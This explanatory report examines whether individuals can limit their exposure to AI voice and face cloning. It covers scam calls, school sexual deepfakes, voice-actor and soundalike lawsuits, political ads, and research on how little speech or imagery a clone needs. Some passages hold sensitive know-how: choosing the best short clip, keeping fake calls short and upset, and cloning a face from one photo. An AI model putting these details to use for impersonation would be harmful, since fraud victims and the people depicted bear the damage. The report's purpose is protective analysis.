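# Can individuals limit their exposure to voice and face cloning?

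## What likeness cloning is, and five cases to test it on

Likeness cloning is the use of artificial intelligence to make speech, pictures or video that other people will take for a particular real person. A likeness is the voice, face or body by which others recognize someone, and a clone is the synthetic copy. Newspapers usually call the copy a deepfake, while American lawmakers often call it a "digital replica". The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024), defines a digital replica as any video, image or audio recording digitally made or manipulated to depict an individual "realistically but falsely", with or without AI and with or without permission. Some people want clones of themselves. The musician Randy Travis, who has limited speech after a stroke, used generative AI to release his first new song in over a decade. Most of the worry concerns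 clones made without the person's consent.

Computers have produced speech for more than fifty years, but for most of that time each new voice required new studio recordings. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes how early systems stitched together recorded fragments of speech. In 2016 Google's WaveNet showed that a neural network could generate the sound wave itself, with natural intonation, and by 2023 systems such as VALL-E could copy a voice from a few seconds of audio. As early as 2019, a UK energy company transferred $243,000 after a criminal used AI to imitate the voice of its parent company's chief executive.

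### Clones, edited recordings and impersonators

Not all synthetic speech copies a particular person. Ordinary text-to-speech reads text aloud in a stock voice, as a car's navigation system does. Voice conversion starts with one person's speech, keeps the words and melody, and replaces the voice with another person's. Voice cloning, in the narrow sense engineers use, generates speech from written text and a numerical description of the target's voice. Conversion and cloning both produce a clone in the everyday sense, because the listener hears only the result.

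Face-cloning software can place a real person in a scene that never happened, put that person's face on another body, or make a still photograph talk. A clone of a whole person on video combines face, body and voice. In 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, after a video call in which the supposed chief financial officer and several familiar colleagues were all fakes (Arshad, 2026, *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*). The company was the British engineering firm Arup.

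An edited recording differs from a clone because it starts from something the person said. If an editor trims "I never said taxes should rise" to "taxes should rise", the result is a lie, but the speaker did say every word. A clone can utter a sentence the person never spoke. Some cases fall between the two. In the 2026 Senate race in Texas, Ken Paxton's campaign ran an ad in which a synthetic James Talarico, the Democratic candidate, delivered Talarico's own remarks about sex and Christianity. According to *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026), the ad combined real statements, sometimes stripped them of context, and altered some of the wording, so a viewer has no way to tell which words were Talarico's.

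A human impersonator needs talent and can give only one performance at a time. Impersonators may also be easier to catch. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which people had more trouble spotting fake political speeches when a text-to-speech system supplied the voice than when an actor did. They also describe a study in which listeners took a cloned voice and the real one for the same person about 80% of the time. Those listeners could tell whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were judging strangers, and a mother knows her daughter's voice far better, but she does not normally hear it under the conditions of a listening test.

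### Samples, embeddings and exposure

A sample is the recording or picture from which someone makes a clone. A speech sample is also called a reference clip, and could be fifteen seconds of a birthday toast that a brother-in-law put on Instagram. The sample requirement is the least material needed to make a clone good enough for a stated purpose and audience. The definition includes purpose and audience because ten seconds of crying down a bad phone line to a frightened parent is much easier to fake than nine hours of audiobook for paying listeners, and the two may need different amounts of material.

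The amount of material needed to clone someone also depends on the method. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on one person's recordings or pictures. In zero-shot cloning, the user instead supplies a sample at the moment of use, and the model copies a person who wasn't in its training data. *Collecting, Curating, and Annotating Good Quality Speech deepfake dataset for Famous Figures* (2025) used both methods to produce fake speech by well-known people. Fine-tuning two models on 1 to 3 hours of each speaker produced markedly better speech. Given only a single reference clip and its transcript, the same two models struggled to match the voice, while newer models did drastically better from one clip. Researchers have used these terms loosely, and the survey *Voice Cloning* (2025) proposes the same distinction, defining zero-shot cloning as the kind that needs no fine-tuning.

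Zero-shot cloning uses an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes a voice or a face so that two recordings of the same person give similar lists. The model takes the embedding and a text and produces speech that fits both. Researchers compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, and they call the result speaker similarity when comparing a real voice with its clone. Embeddings usually have hundreds of numbers, but suppose one had only two. A real voice at (3, 4) and a clone at (4, 3) would have a cosine of (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. An unrelated voice at (4, −3) would score 0. *MiniMax-Speech* (2025) describes a system that combines the two methods. An encoder turns a clip into an embedding without further training, and if more speech is available, the developers adjust only the embedding, which makes it practical to tailor voices for thousands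 of people.

Exposure is all the usable samples of a person's voice or face that a given attacker can reach, no matter who made or posted them. A woman with no social media accounts may still have a voicemail greeting, a recorded webinar at work and thirty seconds in a cousin's wedding video, all of which count. Her exposure varies by attacker because a friend can take a screenshot during a FaceTime call, while a stranger on another continent cannot.

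Official advice focuses on the exposure that people can control themselves. In *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (December 2024), the FBI told Americans to limit "online content of your image or voice" if possible, make their accounts private and accept only followers they know. *Deepfake Media Scams* (2025), a leaflet from the American bankers' charity, the ABA Foundation, includes a similar tip to "limit your digital footprint".

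That advice dates from a time when cloning took a lot of material, or at least makes most sense under that condition. If someone with two hours of speech online deletes nine-tenths of it, twelve minutes remain. That is too little for a system that needs an hour, but it contains 240 separate samples for one that needs three seconds, the figure Arshad gives from tests by the security firm McAfee. Needing less material also makes other people's recordings more useful to a cloner. The cousin's wedding video was no use when cloning took an hour of speech, but it is more than enough when cloning takes three seconds.

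The question of whether individuals can limit their exposure to voice and face cloning now has two parts. The first is whether withholding recordings still protects anyone and, if so, against which attackers and for which purposes. The second is what else might protect people, from code words and consent checks to lawsuits and criminal charges, and how much these measures help the person whose likeness was taken.

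### Five cases

No single kind of victim will do for answering that, because cloning hurts people in quite different ways.

**The phone call.** A parent hears an adult child's voice begging for help and sends money. One morning in May, a man on an unknown number told Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, and played what sounded like the daughter sobbing that she was scared and sorry. Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations, though her daughter was at work the entire time.

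The evidence that this voice was a clone is that the mother thought she recognized it. Kidnapping hoaxes with a stranger screaming in the background are older than voice cloning, so some calls that families blame on AI may not involve it. Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, whose survey Arshad cites, found that 12% of reported scams involved AI or a deepfake, but victims do not always know when AI was used.

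The caller in such a case copies the daughter's voice, presumably from a recording, but takes the money from her mother. Advice to post less therefore asks the daughter to take precautions for her mother's benefit, while a family code word only helps if the mother remembers to ask for it.

**The classmate.** A pupil uses an image generator to turn another pupil's profile picture into a sexual image. Thirteen students and 18 of their parents are suing Lancaster Country Day School in Pennsylvania over similar images. Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026) summarizes their complaint. The families allege that two boys made about 350 such images of at least 59 girls, using school photos, yearbooks, Instagram, TikTok and FaceTime chats, and that both pleaded guilty in March 2026 to 59 felony counts. Focal News' *Union County Mothers Speak Out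 After AI-Generated Nude Images of Their Daughters* (2026) describes a North Carolina case involving AI-generated nude images made from a softball photo of girls aged 13 and 14.

Here the girl in the picture is the one harmed, even if nobody is fooled. Classmates who know an image is fake can still pass it round. The mothers in Union County say the school and community's response has left their daughters isolated. Of the five cases, this one has the attacker closest to the victim, with access to pictures that no stranger would see.

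**The narrator.** A company sells a synthetic voice that it cloned from a voice actor's recordings. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors in New York, allege that Lovo, a voice-generation company, did this to them. According to the law firm Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025), they allege that Lovo employees or founders approached them under pseudonyms on the freelance site Fiverr and repeatedly assured them that the recordings were for internal, academic or test purposes. Each actor received a few hundred dollars, according to the legal blog internetcases, and in 2023 they heard a podcast made with Lovo's software in which Lehrman's friends and colleagues recognized his voice.

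Lovo was selling the voices to its subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025), by the law professor Rebecca Tushnet, quotes the court's account of the marketing, which allegedly set Sage's original Fiverr recordings side by side with the clone. The actors bear the loss, because they now compete with clones of their own voices. Neither could have avoided this by not sharing recordings, since voice actors earn a living by making recordings for strangers.

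**The soundalike.** A firm uses a synthetic voice that resembles someone, though it never used a recording of that person. The closest real dispute involves David Greene, a former host of NPR's *Morning Edition*. He sued Google over the male voice in NotebookLM, a tool that turns documents into podcast-style conversations, after friends wrote to ask whether he had licensed his voice. Greene claims that Google trained the tool on his voice, according to TheWrap. Google calls the allegations baseless and says the voice comes from a paid professional actor, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

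If Greene is right about the training, his case belongs with the narrator's. If Google is right, the voice is a pure soundalike, and Greene could not have prevented it by withholding recordings. The courts have not settled who is right. In October 2026 a California judge overruled Google's demurrer, a request to throw out a claim as legally insufficient even if the facts it alleges are true (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). The ruling lets the suit go on but does not decide where the voice came from.

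Greene describes the harm as personal, saying, "My voice is, like, the most important part of who I am". But Google says it hired an actor, who also makes a living from their voice. A rule that protects Greene against every resemblance would take work away from that actor. Copying would also be difficult to prove, because voice-comparison software is mostly used to match one human recording with another.

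**The satire.** A realistic video shows a politician saying things the politician never said. In the 2026 race for governor of Pennsylvania, the Republican candidate Stacy Garrity ran an ad in which an AI-generated Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor, says the ad "was created with AI, thanks to big, beautiful data centers" and admits to fast-tracking such centers after taking $5 million in political contributions. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) collects this and many similar ads, and cites the Wesleyan Media Project's count of 220 AI-generated ads, with $137 million behind them, through October 11. Shapiro's spokesperson called the ad dishonest. A defender could answer that it discloses its use of AI and makes a political point.

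The politician may lose reputation and votes. Voters may be harmed too, though the experts Walker interviewed worry more about side effects than about people believing the fakes. Nate Persily of Stanford expects bad actors to dismiss real footage as a deepfake. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor points out that a bad impression can last even after people know a video is synthetic. These harms have to be weighed against the freedom to mock people in power, which complicates the case. Candidates have to appear in public, so withholding samples of their voice and face is hopeless.

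### Four questions for every legal remedy

A law can sound protective but do very little for the person whose voice or face is copied. Asking four questions reveals this, whether the law creates a right to sue, a duty on platforms to remove content, or a crime.

A rule may cover some of these cases and not others. A rule against selling someone's voice might help the narrator but not the schoolgirl whose classmate made images of her for free. A rule that requires proof of copying does not cover the soundalike case at all.

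The cases also differ in whether anyone can find and reach whoever is responsible. Lovo is a named company with a product. Del Mastro's caller used an unknown number, and the money went to Mexico. The Lancaster families know which boys they accuse, but they don't know which firms are behind the image generators, so they have had to sue them as "John Doe AI Companies 1-10".

Legal cases over cloning can take years, and lawyers charge for that time. According to the families in the Lancaster case, the images date from November 2023 or earlier, and the guilty pleas came more than two years later. Lehrman and Sage made their recordings in 2019 and 2020, and in July 2025 the court was still deciding which of their claims could go forward. The U.S. Copyright Office wants any new federal law to offer statutory damages, which are preset sums a victim can receive without proving a loss, or to make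 the loser pay the winner's legal fees, so that protection does not depend on a person's wealth.

The person copied might receive money, the removal of an image, an order to stop, or only the knowledge that somebody went to prison. A conviction does not by itself take a picture off other pupils' phones. If the police recovered the $5,400 from the phone call, it would go to the mother, not to the daughter whose voice the caller used.

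## How much recorded speech a voice clone needs

Advice to post less can only work if cloning a voice takes more speech than a careful person leaves accessible to others. Published figures for the amount needed range from two seconds to several hours. Much of the disagreement comes from different standards for a good clone, and some comes from the three-second figure, originally a laboratory setting, being repeated as a slogan.

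### From a clip to a new sentence

A zero-shot system needs a short clip of the person speaking and the text of a sentence the person never said. The text is easier to handle, because software can convert it into phonemes, the separate sounds of a language, so that "knight" and "night" are represented the same way. Systems differ in how they process the clip, which helps explain how many seconds of it they can use.

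One design reduces the clip to a list of numbers called an embedding. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google system that does this. Its encoder was trained on 36 million voice searches by 18,000 people to tell speakers apart. The encoder splits a clip into 0.8-second windows, each overlapping the next by half, converts each window into a list of 256 numbers, and averages the lists to get the embedding. A second network uses the embedding and the phonemes to be spoken to produce a spectrogram, a chart of how much sound there is at each frequency over time. A third network converts the spectrogram into audio.

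A three-second clip gives six such windows and a ten-second clip gives 24. The encoder is already trained to pick out the features that separate one voice from another, so even six windows make a usable average, and each additional window changes that average less. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a summary this small cannot make much use of extra speech. A closer match to a person's voice would require further training on that person's recordings.

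The other design keeps the clip itself. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced VALL-E, a Microsoft system that works much like a chatbot. A codec, or sound-compression software, turns each second of audio into 75 steps of eight codes, so three seconds become 1,800 codes. VALL-E learned to predict the next code from the ones before it by training on 60,000 hours of English speech, mostly audiobooks. To clone a voice, it receives the phonemes and codes of the clip, known as an audio prompt, along with the phonemes of the new sentence. It then continues the sequence of codes as though the same person had kept talking. Withholding the clip from the main stage of the model lowered the similarity score from 0.585 to 0.236.

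A voice cloning system can copy more than the voice from an audio prompt. VALL-E's output echoed when the clip was recorded in an echoing room, and it sounded angry when the speaker in the clip was angry. A clone made from a birthday toast would therefore tend to sound cheerful, which makes it of little use to a scammer imitating a daughter in tears. Some newer systems also take instructions about style, though these can make the result sound less like the person's ordinary voice.

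### Two scores and how to read them

Researchers rarely ask people to judge thousands of clones. They use software, and Zheng and Maleki (2025), in *Selective Classifier-Free Guidance for Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech*, describe the two standard scores. Speaker similarity is the cosine between the embedding *a* of a real recording and the embedding *b* of the clone:

sim(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

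Dividing by the lengths of the two lists means that only their direction counts.

Word error rate checks whether the clone spoke the right words. A speech recognizer writes down what it hears, and the software counts the words that the clone substituted (S), dropped (D) or inserted (I) and divides by the number of words (N) in the intended text:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If the text is "please send the money to this account today" and the recognizer transcribes the clone's speech as "please send money to the account today", one of the eight words is missing and another is wrong. The word error rate is therefore 2/8, or 25%.

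A similarity score of 0.6 is normal for two genuine recordings of the same person. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) reports an average of 0.66 for 100 such pairs, with the middle half scoring between 0.57 and 0.76. Pairs from two different people averaged 0.09. Same-person pairs don't score higher because people do not sound identical from one recording to the next.

A clone can score higher than the real person on resemblance because it copies one particular recording, while the person's own voice changes with the day and mood. *ZipVoice* (Zhu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports similarity scores of 0.690, 0.734 and 0.755 for genuine recordings on three test sets. On the Chinese set, the MaskGCT system scored 0.773. Listeners also rated MaskGCT's clones higher for resemblance, at 4.10 on a five-point scale against 3.36 for genuine speech. A very high score is therefore evidence of faithful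 copying, but it does not show that a relative would pick the clone over the real voice.

### How three seconds became the answer

Until the late 2010s, making a good synthetic voice required long studio recordings of the speaker. LJSpeech, a standard training set, contains 24 hours of speech from a single reader. According to Jia and colleagues, systems that handled many speakers still used tens of minutes of speech from each one. Their own system needed only about five seconds from a speaker who was not in its training data.

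The 2018 clones were recognizable but not convincing. Listeners rated how alike two voices sounded, out of five. Two real recordings of one person scored 4.67, two different people of the same gender scored 2.25, and a clone paired with the person it imitated scored 3.28, roughly midway. Jia and colleagues concluded that the system could produce speech resembling the target's, but "not well enough to be confusable with a real speaker".

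VALL-E closed most of that gap in January 2023 and, according to its paper's summary, needed only a "3-second enrolled recording". In the main listening test, which covered 40 speakers, six raters scored how closely each clip resembled the speaker's voice. The clones scored 4.38 and genuine speech 4.5. On a second set with more varied accents, the clones scored 3.81 and genuine speech 4.29.

The Microsoft team chose three seconds as the clip length for these tests, but it isn't a threshold. VALL-E's similarity score rose from 0.382 with three-second clips to 0.423 with five seconds and 0.484 with ten. That rise may not all reflect better cloning, because the software compared the output with the clip itself, and a longer clip gives it more to compare. Scores for genuine recordings of the same people also rose, from 0.546 to 0.620. A year later, *VALL-E 2* (2024) presented VALL-E's successor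 as the first zero-shot system to reach "human parity".

News stories often add that three seconds of speech give an "85% match". That figure comes from McAfee, the security firm whose tests Arshad cites for the three seconds. McAfee, which sells protection against scams, published it in 2023 as its own researchers' assessment of how closely a clone resembled the original, without a scale or a listening test that outsiders could check. It does not mean that 85% of listeners believed the clone or that 85% of calls would succeed.

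A similarity score means little unless you know which speaker-recognition network produced it. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) scored the same clones with three such networks. Clones from the XTTS-v2 system got 0.575 from one network, 0.816 from another and 0.923 from the third, so a company could honestly call that system a 58% match or a 92% match.

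Vendors have since lowered the minimum. The French company Mistral says in its product documentation, *Text to Speech*, that it can clone a voice from "as little as 2–3 seconds of audio". This is the least audio the software is meant to work with, not the amount that gives the best result.

### What each extra second adds

The most realistic measurements come from Turetzky and Adi (2026), in *What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS?*, who used ordinary YouTube videos. From each recording they took a random 30-second stretch and cut clips of three, five and ten seconds out of it. Several openly available systems then cloned the speaker from every clip. Turetzky and Adi compared the results with other recordings of the speaker from the same video, which avoids the flaw in VALL-E's comparison. Average similarity over 400 recordings rose like this:

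| System | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.650 |
| Chatterbox | 0.522 | 0.573 | 0.622 |
| F5-TTS | 0.538 | 0.603 | 0.663 |

Seven more seconds of speech raised the similarity score by about 0.1, much less than the gap between a stranger's score and the same person's. Longer clips also reduced the number of garbled outputs. With Qwen3-TTS, about 3% of attempts failed outright at three seconds and 1.6% at ten. Averages like these probably understate what a patient attacker can achieve, because the attacker can listen to many attempts and play the best one.

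Mikheev and colleagues ran 82 tests on studio recordings and found that a clone's similarity to the original voice rose as the sample lengthened from about one second to four, then levelled off. Similarity as scored by one network fell sharply below two seconds, and they suspect that the speaker encoder cannot capture a voice from so little sound. The plateau may be partly because they trained the system only on clips of up to four seconds, so longer samples would probably not help it much.

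Other systems keep improving with longer recordings. *RSE-TTS* (2026) tested 30 speakers with clips of roughly 3, 6, 12 and 24 seconds and reported scores of 0.378, 0.448, 0.518 and 0.569. Going from 3 to 12 seconds helped 28 of the 30 speakers, and by 24 seconds all 30 had improved. The system always received an additional embedding drawn from the full 24 seconds, which gave the short clips some help, so the true disadvantage of having only three seconds may be larger.

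Human raters hear less difference between clip lengths than software measures. *MambaVoiceCloning* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how paid listeners rated the resemblance of clones made from 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds of speech. The averages were 3.87, 3.94, 4.02 and 4.03 out of five, each with a margin of about 0.1 either way. The differences between successive lengths fall within that margin, so only the overall upward trend means much. These listeners rated clones made from two seconds of speech only slightly lower than clones made from eight.

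More recorded speech can also make a clone worse. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a Turkish system that a company sells for telephone assistants and narration. In a test with four speakers, the average similarity between clone and speaker rose from 0.56 with 5 seconds of speech to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. The company's own check for whether two recordings come from the same person uses a threshold of 0.45, so the average five-second clone already passed. But with 60 seconds of speech the system got about half the characters wrong, and with 120 seconds it got 90% wrong. Systems designed for long clips do not have this limit.

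Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS*, built a voice-cloning system and gave it between 30 seconds and 30 minutes of one person's speech. They measured timbre, the color of a voice, separately from prosody, which covers pace, pauses, emphasis and melody. The match in timbre stayed roughly level from 30 seconds onward, while the match in prosody improved up to about 10 minutes and then flattened out. A few seconds of speech show what a voice sounds like, but habits such as pausing before a punchline take longer to appear. The model also needed further training to make good use of the longer recordings. An earlier version, given the same ten minutes of speech, did little better on rhythm and melody than an ordinary system given ten seconds.

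These scores cannot be compared across papers. The speaker-recognition networks differ, as the XTTS-v2 clones showed, and can even rank systems differently. IndexTTS2 scored higher than the smaller Qwen3-TTS model on one of Mikheev and colleagues' networks and lower on another. Some teams compare the clone with the clip it was made from, which gives higher scores than comparing it with a separate recording, as others do. Scores also depend on the speech used. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, F5-TTS scored 0.655 on English audiobooks and 0.750 on Chinese recordings. So the Turkish system's 0.56 at five seconds does not show that it is worse than F5-TTS at 0.603. The direction of change within one experiment is reliable, and nearly every team found that scores rise steeply with the first few seconds of speech and then much more slowly.

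### Which seconds, and how clean

Two clips of equal length from the same video can produce quite different clones. Turetzky and Adi used software to test all ten of a person's three-second clips and keep the one that worked best. With the cloning system Chatterbox, this raised similarity from 0.522 to 0.620, about the same as a random ten-second clip. The other systems came nearly as close to their own ten-second results. Largely the same clips gave the closest resemblance across systems, so the advantage depends mostly on the clip and only partly on the tool.

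It is hard to leave only harmless clips online, because a few minutes of speech contains dozens of three-second clips and an attacker needs only one that clones well. The speaker also can't easily tell which clips those are. Within a single video, choosing the clip that software rated cleanest and most natural did not improve the clone's similarity to the speaker's voice.

Noise matters when it differs from clip to clip. When Turetzky and Adi added background noise to some copies of audiobook clips, choosing clips by sound quality raised similarity by 0.113 over choosing at random. Saygili and colleagues found that their system skipped 29 to 49% of the words when the noise was only 12 decibels below the speech, meaning the speech had about sixteen times the power of the noise. A toast recorded in a loud restaurant is a poorer sample than a quiet voicemail greeting, though it may still contain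 a few usable seconds when the background is quieter.

Removing noise from a clip before cloning can make the clone sound better but less like the speaker. *Zero-Shot TTS With Enhanced Audio Prompts* (Giraldo, Peiró-Lilja and colleagues, 2026) tested this on speech from the open internet. Noise removal lowered similarity to the speaker from 0.35 to 0.28 for the F5-TTS model, apparently because the software removes some of the voice along with the noise. Slightly longer clips produced much closer matches on these recordings. Similarity was 0.24 with the shortest clips available, which averaged 5.5 seconds, and 0.35 with the longest, which averaged 7.7 seconds.

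The value of phone-quality samples is harder to judge. Turetzky and Adi kept only videos with a full range of frequencies, so their results reveal little about how well a voice could be cloned from a recorded phone call. Traditional phone lines cut off the higher frequencies, and Giraldo and colleagues found that F5-TTS reproduced the narrow range of its samples. That would be a serious defect in a film, but it may not matter in a fake emergency call, because the victim's own phone line strips out the same frequencies. Developers also prepare for bad audio. Saygili and colleagues passed more than a fifth of their training clips through simulated rooms, microphones, noise and compression.

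Many short clips joined together do not always work as well as one long recording. *When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises* (2026) describes joining short clips and cutting up long ones. As the clips got longer, some speakers' clones improved and others got worse, probably because of the unnatural joins. One unbroken, clearly spoken utterance worked best. But Chen and colleagues trained their long-clip system partly on utterances joined at random, so this obstacle may not last.

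A clone is also weaker when it speaks a different language from the recording, though how much weaker depends on the system. In tests by Mikheev and colleagues, the score fell by about 0.05 when the two languages differed. An early version of Alania-2 scored only 0.41 when cloning from English recordings into Turkish, while a larger model from the same team scored 0.64.

### What further training buys

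Fine-tuning used to take more speech and computing, but Saygili and colleagues now do it with one to five minutes of speech and about two minutes of computing. Across four speakers, similarity as scored by software rose from 0.651 for the best instant clone to 0.770 for the fine-tuned one. More speech did not reliably help. For one speaker, training on 78 seconds gave 0.72 and training on 580 seconds gave 0.68, perhaps because the shorter set came from recordings more like the ones in the test. Their company has not yet run a large listening test.

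Chen and colleagues found a different benefit from more speech, a closer match to the person's delivery. They fine-tuned a strong existing system separately on each of 37 speakers, using an average of about 1.7 hours of speech per person. Timbre scores barely changed, rising from 0.56 to 0.57 in Chinese and from 0.77 to 0.78 in English. But when listeners rated how well the Chinese clones matched the person's real delivery, the fine-tuned clones scored 3.47 out of five, compared with 2.94 for ordinary clones made from ten seconds of speech. The new long-clip system scored 3.53 with only ten minutes of speech and no training on the person. Only three listeners rated each item, so its small lead over fine-tuning is weak evidence that it is better, but it did about as well with far less speech.

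Lehrman and Sage supplied clean, deliberate recordings, which work best for all of these methods. Audiobook buyers listen for hours and have time to notice a voice that never varies its pauses. Fine-tuning therefore matters much more for cloning an audiobook narrator than for a caller who needs only one sentence.

### Enough for whom?

Software scores are a substitute for human judgement, which few studies have measured directly. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid (2025), is the source of the figures that Sun and colleagues report. Listeners took a clone and the real voice for the same person 80% of the time, and correctly told whether a voice was artificial 60% of the time. The recordings they heard were less than twenty seconds long.

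Nadine Lavan and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found much the same on the second question. Listeners took 58% of the clones for human voices, compared with 62% of the real human voices. The figure for real voices is low because people who know that some voices are fake start to doubt all of them. Lavan's team made each clone from a few minutes of speech, however, so the result does not show that three seconds would be enough.

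Both studies used strangers' voices, so they are weaker evidence about phone calls to relatives than about advertisements or podcasts. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a relative might notice errors in the clone's speech habits, which a short clip conveys less well than the sound of the voice. A caller can make these errors harder to notice by keeping the speech short and upset. Sobbing hides the rhythm of ordinary talk, and a mother who believes her daughter is in danger does not expect her to sound normal.

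Knowing a voice can also make a listener easier to fool. If a clone matches what the listener expects closely enough in the first second or two, the listener may hear the rest as the person they know. Similarity scores don't measure this effect. It is one reason the lower figures in the table are plausible for a phone call, even though the evidence for them comes from software and from listeners who didn't know the speaker.

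The studies support the amounts below for each purpose on the systems they tested, but a clone may need more or less speech than that. Some systems can also generate a soundalike voice from a written description, without any recording.

| Purpose | Who has to accept it | Speech needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short clip that resembles the person | Strangers who are not comparing closely | 2–4 seconds | Ratings of 3.87 at 2 seconds and 4.03 at 8 (Kumar and colleagues); a plateau at 4 seconds on one system (Mikheev and colleagues) |
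| One distressed sentence on the phone | A frightened relative | Probably 3–10 seconds | Similarity of 0.52–0.56 at 3 seconds and 0.62–0.66 at 10 (Turetzky and Adi); neither listening study above used relatives |
| Speech that passes for human in a test | Strangers who expect fakes | A few minutes, perhaps much less | 58% of clones and 62% of real voices judged human (Lavan and colleagues); the amount is what the team used, not a minimum |
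| The closest instant copy of the voice | Software that compares voices | 20–30 seconds | 0.64–0.67, against 0.56 at 5 seconds (Saygili and colleagues) |
| The person's rhythm, pauses and melody | Somebody who knows how the person talks | Up to about 10 minutes | Gains level off beyond that (Chen and colleagues); the raters were not acquaintances |
| A voice to sell for narration | Paying listeners, for hours | 1–5 minutes with fine-tuning, and sometimes hours | 0.77, against 0.65 for an instant clone (Saygili and colleagues) |

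## How many pictures a face clone needs, and cloning with no sample at all

Most current systems can clone a face from a single picture. More pictures still improve the result, but how much they help depends on which of several methods the software uses to copy the face.

### Four kinds of face clone

Face swapping puts one person's face on somebody else's head in an existing video, leaving the body, hair and movements unchanged. The first deepfakes, which an anonymous Reddit user posted in late 2017, were face swaps. The software trained one network to reduce any face to its pose and expression, and two more to draw faces, one for the actor and one for the celebrity. To make the swap, it reduced the actor's face in each frame to its pose and expression, then used the celebrity's drawing network to draw the celebrity's face with that pose and expression. Each drawing network learned one face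 from scratch, so it needed hundreds of pictures of that face, and often thousands. The early victims were mostly film actresses, whose work supplied the pictures. Newer tools use a general network already trained on a great many people. They turn one picture into an embedding and redraw the face in the video to match it.

A talking portrait is a still photograph that software animates to match a recording of speech. Microsoft's VASA-1, from April 2024, needed one portrait and one audio clip, and Microsoft chose not to release it. Such software takes the person's appearance from the photograph and generates only the movement. The result tends to keep looking like the person because the head seldom turns far from the angle in the picture.

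Full-body video is harder because the software has to invent the body's movement and often the clothes and surroundings. *OmniHuman-1* (2025) describes a ByteDance system that takes one image and a motion signal (audio, another video or both) and produces anything from a talking head to a full-body performance. OmniHuman-1.5, from later in 2025, also starts from a single image. Video generators of this type keep the identity constant by processing the reference picture alongside the frames they generate, so every frame draws on that picture.

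The last kind is a model fine-tuned on one person. DreamBooth, a Google method from 2022, did this with three to five pictures. It tied the person's appearance to a rare word, which the user could put in a prompt to generate images of the person in new scenes. The fine-tuned model stores the person's appearance in its parameters, so the user no longer needs the pictures. In January 2024, InstantID removed the fine-tuning step, at least for still images, by using an embedding of one portrait.

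| Kind of clone | Material from the person | Where the identity comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Face swap, 2017 | Hundreds of pictures or more | A network trained on that one face |
| Face swap, now | One picture | An embedding of the picture |
| Talking portrait | One portrait, plus any speech | The photograph itself |
| Full-body video | One picture, optionally more | The reference picture, used for every frame |
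| Fine-tuned model | 3–5 pictures with DreamBooth, often 20 or more in practice | The model's parameters |

According to the table, a pupil who wants to make one fake still image of a classmate needs only one recognizable picture of her, such as a yearbook photo. Software that alters only part of a photograph doesn't have to imitate the face, because the real face is still in the picture.

### How close the copies come

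Researchers score face clones much as they score voice clones. A face recognizer, usually one called ArcFace, turns the real picture and each frame of the generated video into embeddings. The identity score is the average cosine:

identity = (1/*T*) × [sim(*r*, *f*₁) + sim(*r*, *f*₂) + … + sim(*r*, *f*_T)]

In the *Slot-ID* (2026) score, *r* is the embedding of the real picture, *f*₁ to *f*_T are the embeddings of the generated faces, and *T* is the number of frames in which the software detects a face. The average therefore leaves out any frame in which the face has become too distorted to detect, so bad clones score better than they should.

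A single picture is now a standard test condition for face cloning. *Identity-Preserving Text-to-Video Generation via Agentic Enhancement and Semantic Repair* (2026) describes a public competition that gave entrants 200 tasks, each with one reference image and one written prompt.

The best scores come from easy conditions. *Beyond Copy-Paste* (2026) gave seven openly available video models three frames of a person talking and had them generate another stretch of the same video. Over 50 clips, the models scored between 0.762 and 0.881. The reference frames could be as few as 20 frames, less than a second, from the target clip, so the lighting, haircut and camera were the same. Somebody working from an old holiday photo would probably do worse. *One Image Is Enough* (2026) generated full-body video from one picture of a person to match TikTok clips. An existing system scored 0.690 on that task,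 though the test used only three clips. *AnyID* (2026) reports 73% for a system that handles changing head angles and movement.

An average can also hide a face that briefly turns into somebody else's. For its main tests, which used products and scanned objects, *Beyond Copy-Paste* adds a penalty for this. It takes the similarity *s* at frames 21, 33 and 49 and computes

S = (*s*₂₁ + *s*₃₃ + *s*₄₉)/3 − max(0, (*s*₂₁ + *s*₄₉)/2 − *s*₃₃)

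Suppose a clip scores 0.8 at the start, 0.5 in the middle and 0.8 at the end. The plain average is 0.7. The middle is 0.3 below the average of the two ends, and subtracting that from 0.7 gives a corrected score of 0.4. A viewer who saw the face slip for a moment would probably agree with the lower score.

The opposite problem is that a model can get a near-perfect match from the recognizer by pasting the reference photo into the video, with the same expression and angle. *AnyID* attributes a competing system's lead on one measure to this copying. *Slot-ID* tried to prevent it with prompts that required substantial movement or a change of viewpoint.

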